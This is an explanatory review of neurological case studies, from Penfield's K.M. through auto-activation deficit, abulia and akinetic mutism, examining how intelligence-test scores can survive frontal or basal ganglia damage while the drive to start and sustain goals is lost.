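# Neurological cases where intelligence survives but goal pursuit collapses

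## Intelligence, drive and how each is tested after brain injury

Some people with brain damage can still reason, follow a conversation and earn ordinary or even superior scores on intelligence tests, yet they no longer start tasks, keep at them or organise them. One patient may sit in a chair for hours until someone speaks to him, while another is busy all day but gets nothing done. Doctors have described such patients since the nineteenth century. Most had injuries to the frontal lobes, at the front of the brain, or to the basal ganglia, deeper structures that work closely with the frontal lobes. These cases bear on the old question of whether the ability to work out how to reach a goal and the drive to pursue it are a single capacity or two that usually occur together.

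The modern form of the puzzle dates from around 1940, when the surgeon Wilder Penfield operated in Montreal on a 27-year-old man he called K.M. A skull fracture at sixteen had damaged both of K.M.'s frontal lobes and left him with severe epilepsy. He had also become violent and erratic, and would go out in winter without proper clothes, or set off to post a letter and forget to do it. Penfield removed about a third of the mass of the frontal lobes, on both sides. The psychologist Donald Hebb tested K.M. before and after the operation. K.M.'s IQ on the Stanford-Binet, the most common intelligence test of the day, rose from 83 to 94, and his score on a revised US Army test rose from 63 to 75 (Brown, 2016, *Hebb and Cattell*).

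*Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) lists several good reasons not to take the rise at face value. (It also puts the second army score at 71.) Hebb used different forms of the Stanford-Binet before and after surgery, and the second form lacked a vocabulary test and tended to give K.M. higher scores. Practice probably helped him on the army test. Most importantly, the tissue Penfield removed was already damaged and causing seizures, so it may have been doing more harm than good. K.M.'s behaviour improved along with his scores. He became popular in his village, served in the army until a seizure ended his service, found work easily and managed his money.

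K.M. is a poor example of the pattern that made him famous because, as far as anyone could tell, he kept both his intelligence and his ability to run an ordinary life. Hebb and Penfield had not found a loss, but they were convinced that so large a removal must have caused one. They suggested looking for it in "initiative and the ability to plan and organize one's affairs", which their tests did not measure. According to the history *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior*, Hebb concluded that either the operation had not affected K.M.'s mental abilities or the tests were too insensitive to detect the change.

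The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber met the same problem on a larger scale, and in 1964 he called it the riddle of frontal lobe function in man. He and his colleague Sidney Weinstein had studied 62 American veterans with penetrating head wounds and 50 others with nerve injuries in an arm or leg. All had taken the Army General Classification Test when they enlisted, so the two men had scores from before the injuries, which researchers almost never have for civilian patients. The veterans took an equivalent test about ten years after they were wounded. *Neurocognitive Outcomes*, by a committee of the US National Academies, reports that men with wounds to the left parietal or temporal lobe, towards the side and back of the brain, scored significantly lower than before, but men with frontal wounds did not.

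However, "no significant drop" is a weaker result than it sounds, because veterans with nerve injuries gained 13 points on average between the two tests, while the brain-injured men as a whole gained only 1.6. A brain-injured man whose score held steady had therefore fallen behind where he would probably have been. Teuber (1972), in *Unity and Diversity of Frontal Lobe Functions*, reported a repeat of the study with 121 wounded men and again found little loss on the army test after frontal injury. But the same men, like those with wounds elsewhere, did markedly worse on a hidden-figures test, which involves finding a simple line pattern within a more complicated one. Teuber thought ordinary intelligence tests "especially unsuitable" for studying frontal injury. He also observed that frontal wounds left some men impulsive and others apathetic, and that many more showed only subtle changes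 or none that a casual observer would notice.

### What the tests measure

An IQ test combines a person's results on a set of short tasks and compares the total with those of other people of the same age. Modern tests fix the average at 100 and spread the scores so that about two thirds of people fall between 85 and 115. Adding up such different tasks makes sense because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The English psychologist Charles Spearman put this tendency down to a common factor, general intelligence or *g*. In its simplest form the idea is that

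score on a test = (loading × *g*) + ability specific to that test + error,

where the loading expresses how strongly the test depends on *g*. This is a description of how scores vary across a population. Whether the abilities also stand or fall together in one injured brain is a separate matter, and Hebb thought they often did not. A patient, he wrote, might rate as a superior adult in vocabulary and as a seven-year-old in remembering designs, and a single overall score for such a patient would hide what had happened.

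This work led to the distinction between fluid and crystallised intelligence. It is usually credited to the psychologist Raymond Cattell, though Brown shows from letters of 1941 that Cattell took much of it from Hebb. Fluid intelligence is the ability to solve new problems by seeing how things are related. In Cattell's account, it grows until adolescence and then slowly declines. Crystallised intelligence is the knowledge and skills that a person needed fluid intelligence to acquire but can now use without it. Cattell likened it to a dead coral formation, whose outline still shows how far the living animals had reached. Someone who has lost much of their fluid ability to a brain injury may therefore still define words as well as ever. Later studies suggest that this happens after frontal damage, so a report of "normal intelligence" is of little use unless the reader knows which test produced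 it.

The IQs in the case reports usually come from the Wechsler scales, first published in 1939. These mix verbal tasks, such as defining words, with practical ones, such as arranging blocks to copy a pattern, so they blend crystallised with fluid ability. Even the practical tasks measure fluid ability imperfectly. Barbey and colleagues used three of them (completing patterns, copying block designs and spotting what is missing from a picture) to study reasoning in wounded veterans, but *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* argues that several of these tasks are not fluid measures. Raven's Matrices are a better measure of fluid ability. In each item, the person picks the missing piece of a pattern of shapes, and the rules behind the patterns get harder to find as the test goes on. Cattell's Culture Fair test also uses shapes, with series to continue and odd ones out to spot.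 It descends from a non-verbal test that Cattell explained through worked examples to minimise the influence of language and schooling.

Other tests measure the executive functions, the processes that plan, switch, inhibit and monitor behaviour. In the Wisconsin card sorting test, a person sorts cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols, and must work out the sorting rule from hearing only "correct" or "incorrect" after each card. The examiner changes the rule without warning once the person has made ten correct choices in a row. In the Stroop test, the person sees colour names printed in ink of a different colour, such as "red" in green, and must suppress the habit of reading to name the ink colour. In verbal fluency tests, the person produces as many words as possible beginning with a given letter in a fixed time.

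These tests detected losses that IQ tests had missed. *Brenda Milner* (Kolb, 2022) describes how Milner, a psychologist who had trained under Hebb, gave the card sorting test to Penfield's patients. Those who lost tissue from the dorsolateral frontal cortex, the upper outer surface of the frontal lobes, completed an average of 3.3 sorting rules before surgery and 1.4 after. Patients with removals from the underside of the frontal lobes and the temporal lobes barely changed, going from 5.3 to 4.9. On a five-minute fluency test, patients with left frontal removals wrote about 35 words despite a mean IQ of 115, while patients with right frontal removals wrote about 57.

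A good score on an executive test does not reliably predict how someone will manage in daily life either. *Assessing the elusive cognitive deficits associated with ventromedial prefrontal damage* (Cato, Delis and colleagues, 2004) describes C.D., a man who suffered a penetrating injury to the lower inner part of his frontal lobes at 26. His work and social life changed dramatically. His verbal IQ was 119 and he did well on the great majority of tests, but he did badly on measures that counted his errors on complicated executive and memory tasks. He seemed to be trading accuracy for speed, which is easy to miss when only correct answers are counted.

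Claims that intelligence survives frontal damage are also limited because they rest on patients who could get through an intelligence test. *Cognitive reserve and cognitive performance of patients with focal frontal lesions*, which used existing hospital records, had to exclude 78 patients. Sixty of them had few or no test results because they could not cope with the testing, and most of those sixty had very large frontal lesions.

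### The steps of pursuing a goal

In 1941, Cattell and his colleagues described test performance as a sum of parts, including inborn ability, familiarity with tests, chance error and changes in the "strength and direction of volition and interest". During a test, the examiner keeps that last part fairly steady by deciding what there is to do, telling the patient to begin, presenting one problem at a time and moving on to the next when it is finished.

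Outside the room the patient has to do all this alone. To post a letter like K.M.'s, a man has to get out of his chair (starting) and feel that the walk is worth the trouble (weighing reward against effort). He must still be acting on his intention ten minutes later without a reminder (keeping a goal in force), and he must not let a newspaper or a talkative neighbour divert him (resisting distraction). If he also has to buy bread before the shop shuts, he needs to fit the two trips together (ordering several goals). He must also have decided to write rather than telephone or let the matter drop (choosing among options). Any of these abilities can fail while the others work, and to an observer the result looks the same each time, because the letter doesn't get posted.

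Researchers divide goal pursuit into stages in different ways. Brown and Pluck, whose model *Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* summarises, traced a path from noticing that something is good or bad, through picturing the reward and selecting an action, to starting the action and carrying it out. Satisfaction with the reward then helps to keep the cycle going. *The anatomy of apathy* centres on the weighing of costs against benefits, which can fail when a person chooses whether to act, while the person persists, or afterwards, when the person learns whether the effort paid off. Most elements of that framework had not been rigorously tested when the review was published, so it is best to treat these schemes as ways of sorting patients rather than as established accounts of how the mind works.

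Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, offer some clinical support for treating the steps as separate. Some people with brain injuries talk readily about their plans and know well what they want to do, but do not start. Another person's prompting may get them started, though they often need further cues to finish.

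### Apathy, abulia and akinetic mutism

Clinicians have three main names for a loss of drive, and many see them as degrees of one condition. The mildest is apathy, a lasting reduction in goal-directed behaviour, interest or emotion compared with how the person used to be. Someone who was never very energetic is not apathetic in this sense. Apathetic people still start things, state their intentions and react to major events, but less strongly and for a shorter time. Abulia is a severe loss of initiative, speech and spontaneous action in a patient who is awake. Akinetic mutism is the most severe of the three. *Frontal-Subcortical Circuits and Human Behavior* (Cummings, 1993) describes patients who lie with their eyes open, hardly move, answer in single syllables if at all, eat only when fed and show no emotion even when in pain. Palmisano and colleagues report that abulia can turn into akinetic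 mutism if it worsens and into apathy if it improves.

A patient with akinetic mutism is easily mistaken for one who is paralysed or unconscious. A paralysed person tries to move, but the signal does not reach the muscles. In akinetic mutism the pathways for sensation and movement still work, but the patient does not start voluntary actions. A comatose patient cannot be roused, whereas one with akinetic mutism is awake and to some degree alert. Depression is harder to distinguish, particularly from apathy, because both can take away a person's interest in things. The usual sign of depression is sadness, guilt or hopelessness, whereas apathetic people may feel very little about their state.

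### The loops between the frontal lobes and the basal ganglia

Damage well below the surface of the brain can produce the same behaviour as damage to the frontal lobes, and the wiring offers a reason. Signals from the frontal cortex run to the striatum, the input station of the basal ganglia, which includes the caudate nucleus and, at its lower end, the nucleus accumbens. From there they pass to the globus pallidus and a neighbouring structure, then to the thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain, and back to the frontal region from which they came. Cummings counted five such loops running side by side. Two serve movements of the body and the eyes. He proposed that damage to each of the other three has its own typical result:

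| Where the loop begins | Typical result of damage |
|---|---|
| Dorsolateral frontal cortex (upper outer surface) | Poor planning, switching and problem solving |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (underside, above the eyes) | Irritable, tactless or impulsive behaviour |
| Anterior cingulate cortex (inner surface) | Apathy and, at worst, akinetic mutism |

The third loop passes through the nucleus accumbens and receives dopamine, a chemical messenger, from cells in the midbrain. Cummings noted that drugs acting on dopamine had successfully treated akinetic mutism.

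Two patients in Cummings's review show that loss of drive can occur without executive problems. Both were apathetic and withdrawn, and both had normal intelligence on testing. One, with damage in and around the nucleus accumbens on both sides, passed the card sorting test and produced words at a normal rate. The other, with bleeding into the globus pallidus on both sides, failed the card sorting test badly. Both also had poor memories.

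The scheme fits less well further along the loops. The pathways run close together in the globus pallidus and the thalamus, so a small injury can damage several at once, and Cummings acknowledged that patients with damage there tend to show mixtures of the three patterns. He also chose reports in which there was already compelling evidence of damage to these loops, so they cannot be used to estimate how often the same behaviour follows injury elsewhere. Apathy can also follow damage outside the cingulate loop. Palmisano and colleagues cite a study by Paradiso and others in which patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes had more symptoms of apathy than patients with damage to the inner side, the opposite of what one would expect from the table. Clinicians can use a scan to form an idea of which part of goal pursuit has failed in a given patient, but they need to observe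 the patient's behaviour closely to find out.

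## Patients who act and think only when prompted

Some patients do almost nothing when alone, yet behave nearly normally as soon as someone asks them to do something. The French neurologists Habib and Poncet described two of them in 1988. One was a respected university professor of 60 who used to start work at three in the morning and still found time for gardening, reading and fine cooking. Over a few weeks he lost interest in all of it. *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) quotes him as saying that he had "no go", had to force himself out of bed and ate only on principle.

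The professor still did some of his teaching, by routine, and attended board meetings, where he never spoke on his own initiative. In the consulting room he sat still and silent until the neurologist asked him something, then gave a brief and sensible answer. The neurologist always ended up asking what he had been thinking about while he sat there. "No, I'm just thinking of nothing," he would reply, "no idea, no question, no thought at all." In seven years of appointments he never started a conversation, never seemed bored or anxious, and did not improve.

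His memory was intact and his concentration normal. Habib rates his intellectual level as high but gives no IQ score. He clearly failed only the Wisconsin card sorting test, where he had not worked out even the first rule after 50 attempts. A brain scan showed several tiny strokes on both sides, which had damaged the front part, or head, of each caudate nucleus. His frontal lobes looked normal.

The other man was a 64-year-old retired police officer with very similar damage. He never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without any, and he ate dishes he used to dislike with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. His test results were normal apart from moderate difficulty with card sorting and the Stroop test. He moved less than before and walked rather like someone with Parkinson's disease, so his case was not purely a loss of drive.

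### The Paris and Marseille patients

Neurologists in Paris had already seen something similar. In 1968 a wasp sting caused a brain disease in a healthy young man. Laplane, Widlocher and colleagues (1981), in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis*, reported that he had dead tissue in the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides, and what they called a mental vacuum. His intellectual and emotional capacities were almost normal. Laplane's group then found the same behaviour in a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning, and published papers on three patients in 1984 and eight in 1989, all with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides.

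In Marseille, Ali-Chérif and colleagues described three more people with carbon monoxide poisoning. The youngest was a woman of 19. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the square of their Corsican village for a short rest before she went home. They found her in the same place after sunset. Another time they left her under an umbrella on a beach, and she lay there for hours as the shade moved away. According to Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M*, which gives her age as 18, she felt the heat but made no effort to move, and suffered second-degree burns.

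The condition has several names. Laplane called it loss of psychic self-activation, and later auto-activation deficit. Others call it psychic akinesia. Habib prefers athymhormia, which the psychiatrists Dide and Guiraud coined in 1922, from the Greek for feeling and impulse, to describe a form of schizophrenia. Levy and Dubois, in *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits*, treat auto-activation deficit as the most severe kind of apathy. The deficit is still milder than akinetic mutism, since these patients walk, dress and answer questions when prompted.

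### What a prompt restores

Patients can behave very differently alone and in company. Baars (2002), in *Empty mind*, quotes several examples from a paper by Laplane and Dubois. One man stood for 45 minutes with his hands on a lawn mower, unable to begin mowing, until his son told him to move. Another lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth and said he was waiting for a light. A businessman whose troubles began with a wasp sting (apparently the same man as in the 1981 report) did almost nothing all day, but could play bridge at a high level when others got him started.

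The deficit affects continuing an action as well as starting one. Ali-Chérif and colleagues noted that their patients' actions tended to stop unless someone kept encouraging them. Mr. M, the man in the Scientific American article, dived into his pool, took a few strokes and sank to the bottom, aware that he was drowning but not much troubled by it. He came up only when he saw his daughter swimming towards him. His case is harder to interpret because he had two large brain tumours, one pressing on the basal ganglia.

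Scientific American reports that patients with auto-activation deficit pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them on. Their scores are good evidence that they still have these abilities, but don't show how much they would use them in everyday life.

Prompting also has limits. Laplane and Ali-Chérif distinguished sharply between what patients start themselves and what others start for them, but Habib reports that in some cases even outside stimulation fails to produce the right behaviour. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy*, a 2019 paper on dementia, describes the reversal of apathy through prompting as partial and temporary. *Loss of psychic self-activation with bithalamic infarction* (Bogousslavsky, Regli and colleagues, 1991) describes two patients with strokes in the thalamus on both sides who responded only to repeated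 stimulation. They showed no formal impairment on neuropsychological tests, but they needed so much direction that they reminded the neurologists of robots.

Intelligence is not always spared. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a patient who lost the ability to start actions unprompted after strokes in both thalami and the right putamen, the part of the striatum next to the globus pallidus. The patient also had executive problems and confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive.

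The professor's failure at card sorting is harder to interpret. He had the usual kind of prompts, since the examiner sat opposite him and responded to every card. But the test requires the person to come up with possible rules unaided, and he may have been unable to do that for the same reason that he had nothing to say. Alternatively, the strokes may have damaged a neighbouring circuit used for planning and switching. The second explanation looks more likely, because one of the apathetic patients in Cummings's review, who had damage around the nucleus accumbens, passed the same test.

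### Empty minds and compulsive counting

The patients' reports of having no thoughts are the strangest part of the condition and the hardest to check, because a neurologist can only ask, and a person who volunteers nothing might not mention a passing thought. Not all patients report this. *Can we still dream when the mind is blank?* (2013) describes 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, of whom six had a complete mental blank and a seventh had a partial one.

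The researchers also woke the patients, and 13 healthy people, during REM sleep, the stage in which people dream most vividly. Four of the patients (31%) reported some mental activity, against 92% of the healthy group. Two of those four had blank minds by day. The patients' dreams were short and simple, with nothing bizarre or emotional in them. The researchers suggested that the brainstem, which is active in REM sleep, stimulated the cortex to produce imagery that the patients did not produce when awake. If so, the parts of the brain that form mental images still worked and only needed something to activate them.

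The emptiness does not seem to distress patients. The wasp-sting businessman found his condition surprising but not boring. Depressed people, by contrast, tend to dwell on negative thoughts. Even so, in a survey of British neurologists and psychiatrists that Habib cites, fewer than half believed disorders of drive were distinct from depression.

Some patients also have compulsions. One of Laplane's early patients felt an "absolute necessity" to count until reaching a multiple of nine. Another patient lay in bed counting the ceiling tiles, and others switched lights or televisions on and off. In the first wasp-sting case, the compulsions were the most disabling symptom, but the man had none of the anxiety or doubt that usually accompanies obsessive-compulsive disorder. In *Obsessive-compulsive disorders caused by basal ganglia diseases*, Laplane (1994) found symptoms ranging from behaviour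 that met the full criteria for the disorder to simple repeated movements or thoughts.

The counting is hard to reconcile with the idea that these patients cannot start anything by themselves, since nobody asked them to count. But counting has no goal beyond itself and needs no new decision at each step. Laplane thought an underactive striatum led to compulsive mental activity in place of ordinary thought. Habib does not consider compulsions essential to the condition, because many patients with the same inertia have none.

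### How a small injury could stop a person acting

The injuries in these cases are often tiny compared with their effects. Habib explains this with a model, which he calls speculative, based on the loop that Cummings linked to apathy.

When the sun reaches a healthy person, signals from the skin arrive at the amygdala, which links sensations with whether they are good or bad for the person. The hippocampus compares the situation with past experience. Both send signals to the limbic striatum, the part of the striatum most involved in emotion. Dopamine keeps this part responsive. The signals then pass to the globus pallidus, where many fibres converge on a few cells, and on to the thalamus and cortex. The limbic striatum also drives two neighbouring loops, one for movement and one for thought. Habib compares the three loops to gears turning together. When all three are active, the person gets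 up or starts to wonder where the shade has gone.

An injury that stops the limbic loop leaves the other two loops undamaged but with nothing to activate them. The woman feels the heat but stays where she is. If someone tells her to move, the words can bypass the injury and reach her frontal lobes through the language areas of the cortex, and she moves normally. On this model, a prompt can restore action and thought but not emotional expression, which depends directly on the damaged loop.

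The model also explains why the site of the injury can vary. A break anywhere in the loop should have the same effect, as long as the loops on both sides of the brain are broken. Habib supports this with patients who had damage to the caudate on one side and the globus pallidus on the other. Another of his patients had a stroke in the right caudate and, several years later, a second in the white matter beneath the inner surface of the left frontal lobe. The loss of drive appeared only after the second stroke, when both loops were broken.

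Other figures suggest that the model is incomplete. Habib cites a series of 25 people with strokes or bleeding in the caudate, 15 of whom had abulia, some with damage on one side only. He suggests that such cases may be temporary. Bhatia and Marsden, in *The behavioural and motor consequences of focal lesions of the basal ganglia* (1994), put the rate of abulia much lower, at 28% of patients with caudate lesions and 10% of those with lesions of the globus pallidus or putamen. Most people with damage in these structures therefore keep their drive, and nobody could have predicted the professor's condition just from knowing about his caudate stroke.

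### Activation or emotion

Laplane and Habib agreed on roughly where the damage was but not on which function was lost. Laplane thought that the basal ganglia provide a general activation, without which the frontal cortex does not start actions or thoughts on its own. Scans gave this idea some support. Laplane's group measured energy use across the brain in seven of the eight patients in the 1989 series and found that the prefrontal cortex was underactive compared with the rest.

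Habib replied that this places the real problem in the cortex and leaves no room for a separate system of motivation. He argued that the fault lies in turning feelings about things into action, and pointed out that the police officer had reduced blood flow in the basal ganglia but normal flow in the frontal lobes. The scans do not settle the question, though. Bogousslavsky and colleagues found reduced blood flow in the inner frontal lobes of their two patients, and on either account a region of cortex that no longer receives signals from the loop is likely to become less active.

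The two sides also described the patients' emotions differently. Habib attributed the condition to a flattening of feeling, as when the police officer stopped preferring one food to another. Laplane and Dubois reported that their patients reacted appropriately to good and bad news, but only briefly. A retired teacher quoted in Scientific American falls somewhere in between. She called her nephew's death tragic and said that it would once have devastated her but was now "really not such a big deal".

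In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) measured emotional response separately from action. They tested 13 patients with auto-activation deficit, all with damage to the striatum and globus pallidus on both sides, and 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication. Everyone squeezed a handgrip in two tasks. In one, the researchers told them how hard to squeeze. In the other, they could win different amounts of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. During the tasks, the researchers also recorded skin conductance, which changes with slight sweating and gives a rough measure of emotional response.

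The patients with auto-activation deficit and the Parkinson's patients did equally well when following instructions, and their skin responded to the money to the same extent. But only the Parkinson's patients adjusted how hard they squeezed to the sum on offer. In the patients with auto-activation deficit, the body's reaction to a possible reward did not affect how hard they tried.

People with Parkinson's disease, the comparison group, lack dopamine in the striatum and are often apathetic themselves, so the fact that they still adjusted their effort strengthens that part of the result. The skin-response finding is weaker, because a response equal to theirs is not necessarily normal. The result fits Habib's account well if the fault is a broken link between feeling and action, and he allowed that patients might feel more than they expressed. It counts against the stronger idea that patients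 do nothing because nothing matters to them. Laplane's account can also accommodate the result, since it predicts trouble with anything self-driven, but it does not explain why the link to reward in particular should fail.

### A patient whose drive came back first

If drive and reasoning depend on different circuits, one might recover without the other. Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, describe a patient in whom this seems to have happened. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose circulation collapsed after a heroin overdose. He spent 15 days in a coma. When he woke, he spoke and acted only when prompted, and he said his mind was completely empty. He also had mild compulsions to count and check things.

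Over the first 15 months, his doctors tried the psychiatric drug carpipramine, the antidepressant fluvoxamine, and levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. None of them made a difference, although dopamine drugs restored the response to reward in another patient, KD.

Three years after the overdose, LD had nevertheless improved a lot. He chose films to watch, went shopping regularly and said he was dreaming again. His scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference had improved by about 75% since the assessment at 15 months. He still needed help with anything that took planning, and his score for carrying out practical activities had improved by only 15%. His test results over the same period were as follows.

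| Test (typical score) | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Raven's Matrices (100) | 99 | 92 |
| Wechsler verbal scale (100) | 79 | 84 |
| Letter fluency (16 words) | 3 | 9 |
| Card sorting, modified version (5 rules) | 2 | 3 |
| Stroop, naming the ink colour of mismatched words (45) | 16 | 29 |
| Words recalled without cues (39) | 15 | 13 |

LD's Raven's score of 99 is the most useful evidence here that intelligence can survive a loss of drive. It is an average score on a test of fluid intelligence, and he got it while most of his loss of drive was still present. This is better evidence than a general statement that a patient's intellect was normal. By 36 months his score had fallen slightly, by seven points, while his drive had improved. His verbal score was low, but he had only eight years of schooling, and without tests from before the overdose no one can tell how much he had lost.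 The Raven's score also came late, since at four months he had shown too little initiative to complete the assessment.

Riveros and colleagues describe his executive problems as stable, with slight improvement in a few areas, but their table suggests somewhat more improvement than that. LD produced three times as many words on the fluency test at 36 months as at 15, and his Stroop score nearly doubled, though both remained well below typical. Fluency depends partly on a person's readiness to keep producing words, so he may have improved partly because his drive was returning. His movements had also become quicker and better coordinated, which may have made him look more motivated than he was. The rating scales did not always match the clinical picture either. LD said that his compulsions had stopped, but his score for them had not changed.

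The researchers attribute the uneven recovery to the location of the damage. It was worst in the upper part of the striatum and globus pallidus, which they link to planning and other executive functions, and it spared most of the lower part, which they link to motivation. They suggest that oxygen loss injured the lower part without killing it, so it could recover. Two earlier cases support this division. A patient with dead tissue in the lower globus pallidus on both sides lost drive but had no executive problems, and one with damage to the upper part on both sides had executive problems but could still start things without prompting. But LD also had reduced blood flow in both prefrontal regions and a shrunken hippocampus, which may account for his poor memory.

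Habib discusses a 58-year-old man who recovered in the opposite order. He had been a successful travelling salesman until small strokes damaged the thalamus on both sides. At first he had trouble with memory, abstract reasoning and drive. The cognitive problems gradually disappeared over the next year, but he still stayed in bed each morning until someone encouraged him to get up. Once dressed, he went back to bed or sat in an armchair for the rest of the day.

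## Akinetic mutism and the anterior cingulate cortex

The professor with the caudate strokes sat in silence but answered sensibly when his neurologist asked him something, whereas patients with akinetic mutism usually don't answer. The neurosurgeon Hugh Cairns first described the condition in 1941, in a patient with a cyst in the third ventricle, according to *Free Will, Freedom of Choice and Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration*. The third ventricle is a narrow, fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, between the left and right thalamus. It lies well behind the frontal lobes, which neurologists now mainly associate with akinetic mutism.

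A stroke can produce the same state by destroying the inner surfaces of both frontal lobes, where the anterior cingulate cortex lies. This is rare because each side has its own artery. In *Unique Presentation of Akinetic Mutism and Coexisting Thyroid Storm Relating to Stroke*, Kurukumbi, Dang and colleagues (2014) describe a 48-year-old woman whose son found her unresponsive. They suspect she had an unusual arrangement of blood vessels, so that one blockage cut off the blood supply to both sides. She was alert and followed things with her eyes, but she did not respond to any command and showed no emotion.

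Other problems complicate her case. The stroke had also damaged the head of her right caudate nucleus and weakened her right side. She also had a thyroid storm, a dangerous excess of thyroid hormone that can itself impair thinking. She improved for about a week on bromocriptine, a drug that mimics dopamine, and then got worse again. Later she recovered enough to move to a rehabilitation centre.

Damage on one side usually has a milder effect than damage on both sides. Grunsfeld and Login (2006), in *Abulia following penetrating brain injury during endoscopic sinus surgery*, write that an injury to the cingulate loop on either side can cause abulia, while akinetic mutism occurs when the anterior cingulate fails on both sides.

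Damage to the cingulate may not cause all of the mutism, though, because a large stroke can also destroy the supplementary motor area, a nearby region that helps to start movements, and the fibres between the two. Surgeons who remove tumours from the inner frontal lobe sometimes see patients wake up mute and weak on one side. This is called supplementary motor area syndrome, and it usually passes. *The Frontal Aslant Tract and Supplementary Motor Area Syndrome* (Briggs, Allan and colleagues, 2021) compared 23 patients from before their surgeon began to spare a bundle of fibres called the frontal aslant tract with 22 from afterwards. The temporary syndrome appeared in 11 of the first group and only 2 of the second. The surgeon may have become more careful in other ways too, but the result suggests that cutting a connection can leave a person mute even when the cingulate is intact.

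### Signs at the bedside

Doctors can easily mistake akinetic mutism for locked-in syndrome, in which brainstem damage paralyses almost the whole body but leaves the person conscious. *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* (Surdyke, Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) explains how doctors told the two apart in a 32-year-old woman who was awake but silent and motionless after a head injury.

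Small signs can show that a person with akinetic mutism is still able to move. Muscle tone and reflexes are normal, and the person still puts out an arm to break a fall, though perhaps late, and may swat a fly. Some patients also show the telephone effect, in which they do not speak to the people around them but answer a ringing telephone and say "hello".

The woman did none of these things and did not even pull away from pain, yet she followed instructions with her eyes without delay. A scan in the sixth week after her accident showed a small injury in the pons, the part of the brainstem that carries signals for movement. In rehabilitation she learned to carry out three-step commands with her eyes, and by the fifth week there she correctly answered every question about herself and her situation.

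The telephone effect is good evidence that a patient can still hear, recognise a familiar sound and speak. The effect may occur because a ringing telephone calls for one fixed response, which the person has made thousands of times, while a visitor's question requires the patient to work out what to say. This explanation is only a guess based on bedside observations, but it would fit with the milder auto-activation deficit, in which an ordinary question is enough to get an answer.

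### Whether intelligence survives

A patient who neither speaks nor points cannot take an intelligence test. The bedside signs are little help either, because following a moving object or saying "hello" takes no reasoning. When the woman with strokes on both sides of the brain ignored a command, she may have understood it but not acted, or she may not have understood it.

The case of LD, the kitchen aide who had taken a heroin overdose, shows that one way around the problem is to test the patient again later. Judging by his later Raven's score, doctors might well have been wrong to call him intellectually impaired when he could not finish his first assessment. But his reasoning could also have recovered in the meantime, and he was never as unresponsive as a patient with akinetic mutism.

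People with abulia can take tests, but they do not always do well. Grunsfeld and Login's patient was a 57-year-old woman who worked full time with children with learning disabilities, worked another 20 hours a week as a home health aide, and was active in her church. During sinus surgery, the surgeon accidentally went through the bone into her brain. The injury ran through the right caudate nucleus to the front of the right thalamus. Afterwards she sat at home doing nothing and did not even want to drive.

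Her doctors ruled out depression as the main cause. She scored in the mild to moderate range on a standard depression questionnaire, but most of her points came from symptoms such as low energy and loss of interest, which abulia also produces. She scored low on sadness, guilt, worthlessness and hopelessness. Amantadine, a drug used for Parkinson's disease, helped somewhat, and her difficulties soon returned if she missed a few doses.

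The tests also found executive problems and mild disinhibition. She complained of poor concentration, and her family found her forgetful. Grunsfeld and Login give no IQ score, so her case is good evidence of a loss of drive without severe depression, but not of intact intelligence. Cummings's patient with damage around the nucleus accumbens is better evidence of intact intelligence. The idea that intelligence survives in akinetic mutism itself is an extrapolation from these milder cases.

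### Stimulating the cingulate

If damage to the anterior cingulate takes away the urge to act, stimulating the region might produce that urge. Josef Parvizi and his colleagues at Stanford reported such an effect in 2013 in two men with severe epilepsy. They had implanted electrodes in the men's brains to find where the seizures began, and they passed small currents through one site after another. *Can free will be modulated through electrical stimulation?* (Strong, 2014) reports that the electrodes covered four deep regions and that the seizures turned out to come from the temporal lobes.

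One of the sites was in the anterior midcingulate cortex, the rear part of what other researchers call the anterior cingulate. Stimulation there made the first man's chest tighten and his heart speed up. Yong (2013), in *Electric Brain Stimulation Triggers Eye-of-the-Tiger Effect*, quotes him as saying he felt he was riding into a storm on the far side of a hill and had to get across. When Parvizi asked whether the feeling was negative or positive, the man called it "more of a positive thing", an urge to push harder and get through. The second man felt shaky in the neck, and his heart beat more strongly. He worried that something bad was about to happen and felt he had to fight his way through it.

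The team also ran sham trials, going through the same motions without switching on the current. Both men had the feeling every time the team stimulated this spot and never in the sham trials. Stimulation 5 mm away did not produce the feeling.

Patients in this situation seldom imagine effects. *Causal Mapping of Bodily Awareness and Mesoscale Circuit Organization* (Lyu, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger follow-up from Parvizi's laboratory, reports that patients felt something in only 3 of 1,837 sham trials. Sham trials can show that the current caused a feeling, but not that the patient described it accurately. Strong points out that the questioner also seems to have been running the stimulation, and that some of the questions were leading. After the first man compared his experience to driving into a storm, the researcher also asked the second man about driving, who laughed and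 replied that he didn't get to drive.

Jahn, a blogger on brain imaging, suggested a simpler explanation: the current made the heart beat faster, and the patient looked for a reason. Someone about to have brain surgery and hoping it would succeed might read a pounding heart as determination, while someone in a frightening place might read it as fear. Michael Greicius, one of Parvizi's co-authors, saw the racing heart and the determination as parts of the same process. He told Quanta Magazine's *Inside a Brain Circuit, the Will to Press On* that the network around this site prepares the body whenever there is a challenge to meet. Two patients are too few to decide between these explanations.

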